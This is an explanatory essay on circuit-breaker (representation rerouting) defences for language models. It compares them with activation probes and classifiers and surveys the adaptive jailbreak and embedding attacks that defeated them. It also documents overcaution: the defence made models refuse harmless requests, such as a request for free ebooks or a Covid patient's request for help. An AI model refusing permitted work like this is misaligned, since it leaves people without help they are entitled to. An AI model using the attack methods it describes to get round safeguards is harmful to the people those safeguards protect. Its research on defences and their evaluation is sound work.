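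To measure how often models refused harmless requests, Zou and colleagues used 500 such requests from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted both stock apologies and meaningless output as refusals. RR raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused 20.6%. The rates with RR looked modest by comparison, although Llama-3's had nearly tripled.

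The research group Confirm Labs tested the models within days of their release in July. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (mikes, 2024), posted on LessWrong, reported that refusals of harmless prompts had risen from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a benchmark built to provoke over-refusal. In the discussion, tbenthompson, who had run the tests, also compared several models on OR-Bench and 200 WildChat requests.

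| Model | Refusals on WildChat | Refusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B + RR | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The WildChat figures broadly agree with those of Zou and colleagues, and the increase there is only seven refusals in 200. On OR-Bench, the RR model refuses more than four times as often as any other model in the table.

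The benchmarks differ so much because their prompts were gathered in different ways. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) observed that ordinary prompts produce very few refusals, since over-refusal happens near the border between harmless and harmful. They therefore had a language model write harmful prompts and then rewrite each one into five harmless prompts that still looked risky. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 prompts made this way. WildChat, by contrast, contains whatever people happened to ask. Zou and colleagues kept only the WildChat requests labelled non-toxic, as did tbenthompson, and this filter probably removed some of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests that OR-Bench collects.

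Some harmful prompts must have slipped through the vote, but Cui and colleagues estimate that they make up under 2% of the benchmark, too few to explain the 38.5% refusal rate. Some older models refused even more OR-Bench prompts (73% for Claude 2.1 and 49% for an early version of GPT-3.5), though newer models mostly refused fewer. In effect, RR moved a well-calibrated 2024 model back towards the behaviour of 2023. The retain set included XSTest, whose 250 prompts were written for the same purpose as OR-Bench's, but training on them evidently did not stop the model from refusing other prompts of the same kind.

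Most of the WildChat refusals that tbenthompson read had little to do with danger. For example, Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification, which the AI grader counted as a refusal. This explains how Claude 3 Opus could look far stricter than the RR model on one benchmark and far more lenient on the other. The RR model's additional refusals were different. It refused to suggest websites with free ebooks, while the original Llama-3 suggested Project Gutenberg, and it refused to help a user with Covid who wanted treatment "without breaking the law". In tbenthompson's view, the model had come to react more to alarming words and concepts than to the request as a whole. Another participant pointed out that this could not be the full explanation, because the model also caught harmful requests without such words and harmful requests in French.

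One reader doubted that refusing suspicious wording was a flaw. Hardly anyone asks how to install Python "without unauthorized access", and a developer might be happy to have a model refuse such requests in return for better protection. That position is reasonable for the stranger prompts, but harder to defend for the user with Covid or for a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. Cui and colleagues give the shopkeeper's question as an example of one a model should answer.

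In reply, tbenthompson argued that over-refusal also affects how to read the robustness results. A developer decides where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests and, separately, how hard it should be to trick the model into crossing it. Moving the line so that the model refuses more requests makes it look harder to trick, because it also refuses more attacks. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Cui and colleagues found the same link across 32 models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the rates of refusing harmful and harmless prompts. Zou and colleagues' own ablation also suggests this link, since the version of RR without refusals in its retain set was both the most robust and the worst at conversation.

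A stricter threshold for refusal probably explains part of RR's improvement, but is unlikely to explain all of it. R2D2 refused three times as many WildChat requests as Mistral with RR, yet its average attack success rate was also three times as high. Llama-3 already refused most plain harmful requests before RR, but this did not stop prefilling attacks. Even tbenthompson, who thought the gains were smaller than they looked, called the paper "a major step forward in adversarial defense". To find out how much smaller the gains are, researchers would have to compare defences that refuse the same share of OR-Bench prompts.

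## The doubts about circuit breakers and what the tests showed

Fabien Roger, an alignment researcher, questioned the circuit-breaker results on the Forum in June 2024, before anyone outside the team could run the models. Roger wanted to see attacks by outsiders and comparisons with simpler methods before people got excited. Both arrived in July, when Gray Swan AI released its code.

### Rerouting against a simple probe

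Roger's main doubt was whether representation rerouting (RR) did anything that a much simpler tool could not. The only plausible explanation, in Roger's view, was that the model classifies a prompt as harmful or harmless and scrambles its own activations if the prompt is harmful. A model that does this must contain a classifier, so developers should be able to read its output and act on it directly. They could do so with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A linear probe gives each token t a score:

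p_t = σ(w·h_t + b)

Here h_t is the activation vector at that token, training sets the weights w and b without changing the model, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. If any token in an answer scores above a threshold, the system stops the answer and sends a refusal.

Roger also thought this field had a poor record of checking elaborate methods against simple ones. The example was RMU, the earlier unlearning method, which came from an overlapping team and which outsiders had simplified within days. Roger then made four predictions:

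| Prediction | Probability | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Probes using the same data match or beat circuit breakers | 70% | 6 months from the data's release |
| No laboratory uses a method closer to circuit breakers than to probing and adversarial training | 70% | 1 year |
| Someone finds good text-only jailbreaks for whatever the team open-sources | 80% | 3 months |
| Someone finds good text-only jailbreaks for whatever is public through an API | 50% | 3 months |

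Roger later limited the last two to Cygnet, because the paper already showed that RR alone could fail.

A co-author of the paper replied before the release. This was apparently Dan Hendrycks, since the reply mentions earlier papers by Hendrycks as the writer's own. The co-author was puzzled by the third prediction, which left a 20% chance that nobody would break the model in three months, and wrote that lasting more than a day would already be a tremendous advance. The co-author said the team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week, while experienced jailbreakers it invited had struggled. The team had considered a detection method but never tried one. The co-author wrote that the work would still be a contribution if a probe did equally well, because performance mattered more than the type of method.

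Zou and colleagues then ran the comparison and added it to the July version of their paper. They trained linear probes and small neural network (MLP) probes on the data they had used for RR. They set the thresholds so that the probes refused about as many harmless WildChat requests as RR did. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Llama-3, linear probe | Llama-3, MLP probe | Llama-3 + RR | Mistral, linear probe | Mistral, MLP probe | Mistral + RR |
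|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| TAP-T | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 17.5 |
| GCG | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| Optimised input embeddings | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Average | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

The comparison in the GCG and embedding rows favours the probes. Both attacks make repeated small adjustments, each chosen to make the model more likely to comply. With RR, the defence is part of the model, so the attacks optimise against it directly. A probe is only applied to the result afterwards, so the attacks are not optimised to avoid activations that it would flag. An attacker who knew about the probe would include its score in the search and would probably succeed more often. Zou and colleagues acknowledged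 this weakness in the test.

These attacks may also understate how vulnerable RR is, because scrambled activations make it harder for such a search to progress, as Roger had pointed out. The other three rows use ready-made prompts, which avoid both problems. In those rows, RR beat the MLP probe in all three cases on Llama-3 and in two of three on Mistral.

The defences may not have been equally strict. WildChat contains few of the risky-sounding requests that RR tends to refuse, and Zou and colleagues reported no OR-Bench figures for the probes. If the probes refused fewer of those requests than RR did, part of RR's lead would come from a stricter threshold.

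After a day of experiments with the released code, Roger conceded that the first prediction was wrong. The probe set-up was reasonable, apart from a data-processing mistake that had little effect on the results. Roger also found that the RR model was surprisingly good at classifying harmful prompts, and that it usually refused outright instead of stopping partway through an answer. This behaviour fits Roger's original hypothesis fairly well.

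Roger still expected probes to match RR if researchers put as much work into them as Zou and colleagues had put into RR, because he thought it would be odd for training on an indirect target to generalise better than training a classifier directly. A reader suggested RR had done better because its adapters gave it more parameters to adjust. Roger quickly tried a classifier with adapters. It did worse than the linear probe, but he thought better tuning might change this.

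Later work on probes did not include a rematch with RR, but it did show how much tuning matters. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. Their labels applied to whole exchanges, while a live system has to score each token before the exchange is complete. They therefore averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position's contribution to the training loss:

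w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score at token t, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The probe is penalized very little for treating the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm. Each change reduced attack success, and the two together worked best. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. But those attacks were recorded in advance, so this test also didn't include an attacker who adapts to the probe.

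Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, partly because of how they combined token scores. If 50 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 4 and the rest score −1, the mean is −0.975, which looks harmless, but the maximum is 4. Designs that relied on the highest scores handled long prompts better. Roger had also found in 2024 that the maximum worked much better than the mean. DeepMind's best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

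### What the laboratories adopted

Roger's prediction about laboratories appears to have come true. In the public documents of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, the closest thing to adoption was a draft risk framework from February 2025, in which xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, listed circuit breakers among the safeguards it "may potentially utilize". The version xAI (2025) published that August listed safety training, system prompts, and input and output filters, but did not mention circuit breakers. The framework xAI (2026) issued in June 2026 has much the same list.

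Anthropic chose classifiers that read text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described one classifier that screens prompts and another that screens answers as the model writes them, and reported that the answer classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking. According to Anthropic, this first generation reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham and colleagues later added a probe that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In December 2025 they tested it on live traffic in a shadow deployment, which runs alongside the real service, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

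Kramár and colleagues report that Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the new safeguards on Fable 5 as classifiers.

The evidence for Roger's prediction is incomplete, since developers don't publish their full training methods and one of them could have used rerouting without saying so. Gray Swan AI did use circuit breakers in its Cygnet model, although Roger presumably had larger developers in mind. One practical reason to prefer a separate classifier is that a developer can change its threshold without retraining the model.

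### Attacks designed for the defence

Zou and colleagues had used the embedding attack to approximate a worst case, since it is not limited to real words. In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler improved the attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raising its success rate from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral with RR and from 9.6% to 100% on Llama-3 with RR.

The same attack had a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so it does not show that RR is weaker than ordinary safety training. Schwinn and Geisler called the threat unrealistic for closed models and recommended the attack as a sanity check. In other fields, attacks with this much freedom are expected to succeed every time, so a low success rate suggests the test was too weak. The embedding results in the original evaluation and in the comparison with probes therefore no longer count as evidence for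 RR.

Confirm Labs reported that the RR model was moderately vulnerable to a variation on a standard attack and highly vulnerable to another attack, which used internal activations to search for a text prompt. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion reported that someone had jailbroken Cygnet within three hours. If so, at least one of Roger's two predictions about Cygnet came true.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published a broader test, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they tried to break twelve defences with attacks adapted to each. An automated attack on circuit breakers succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. The attack used text, so the caveat about embedding attacks does not apply to it.

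Their explanation is less convincing than their result. They group circuit breakers with defences that train on a fixed set of attacks and fail on new ones, but RR trains on harmful answers rather than attacks. They also argue that robust training must generate its perturbations inside the training loop, and that even this protects only against the kind of perturbation used. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does generate its perturbations inside the loop, but it was not among the twelve defences, so the result for circuit breakers doesn't show how LAT would do.

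Filters outside the model also failed. Nasr and colleagues tested four meant to stop prompt injection, in which third-party text hijacks the model. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth, but they still considered filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Kramár and colleagues likewise wrote that their own techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", though their findings had informed a working deployment.

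### What counts as breaking a defence

Confirm Labs based its finding of "moderate" vulnerability on a single harmful request, which started an argument on LessWrong. One critic objected that the testers had tuned and tested their attack on that same request. The critic wanted to know how much work RR added for attackers. In the critic's view, it would be a very strong result for RR if a standard attack needed four times as many runs per success and a target chosen by hand for each request, and still worked only inconsistently.

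Another participant answered that a single case can be informative, because security methods are judged by their worst case. tbenthompson added that the successful variation was only the fourth one tried. That suggests such failures are not rare, but one request is too few to tell how often the attack would work or how much effort it would usually take. Zou and colleagues had not claimed that their model was unbreakable, so it was more useful to measure how much effort an attacker would need.

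The critic also warned that some apparent jailbreaks produce useless answers, and automated judges add further errors. Roger ran an embedding attack on Llama-3 with RR using 50 requests, and the judge rated 50% of the attacks successful, compared with the published 9.6%. Roger attributed the difference to relying on the judge alone, whereas Zou and colleagues had filtered its decisions by hand.

Schwinn and Geisler's first improvements brought the success rate on Llama-3 to 51.7% using the same judge, so part of the apparent rise from 9.6% may come from the grading, though grading is unlikely to explain the final 100%. They checked 20 outputs from each model by hand and found one false positive. They also found that three of 20 answers the judge had marked as safe were harmful.

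A request also counts as broken in the 100% figure if any one of several answers succeeds. An attacker who succeeds on 10% of independent attempts against a defence will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 88% of the time. Which of these two rates matters depends on whether the attacker can keep trying.

Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, and warned that automated judges can be fooled. They asked whether a defence could be broken at all, and did not consider it secure just because breaking it took a day on a GPU cluster. This standard makes sense for a claim of robustness, but it can't distinguish a defence that fails in minutes from one that fails after weeks of expert work.

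Cunningham and colleagues did measure the cost. They paid people to attack four systems and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions that an AI grader judged at least half as good as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Relative computing cost |
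|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

The compute savings are clear, but the tests don't establish how the systems rank by robustness. If vulnerabilities occur independently, one discovery in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the oldest system's rate. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. Nobody in the paid programme had found one for the previous version either, but experts working outside the programme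 did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. One hypothetical example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. When the flaw became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have rated high, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. On a similar scale for other harms, a jailbreak of Llama-3-8B could rate zero even if it worked every time, as long as the answers added nothing to what an attacker could already find.
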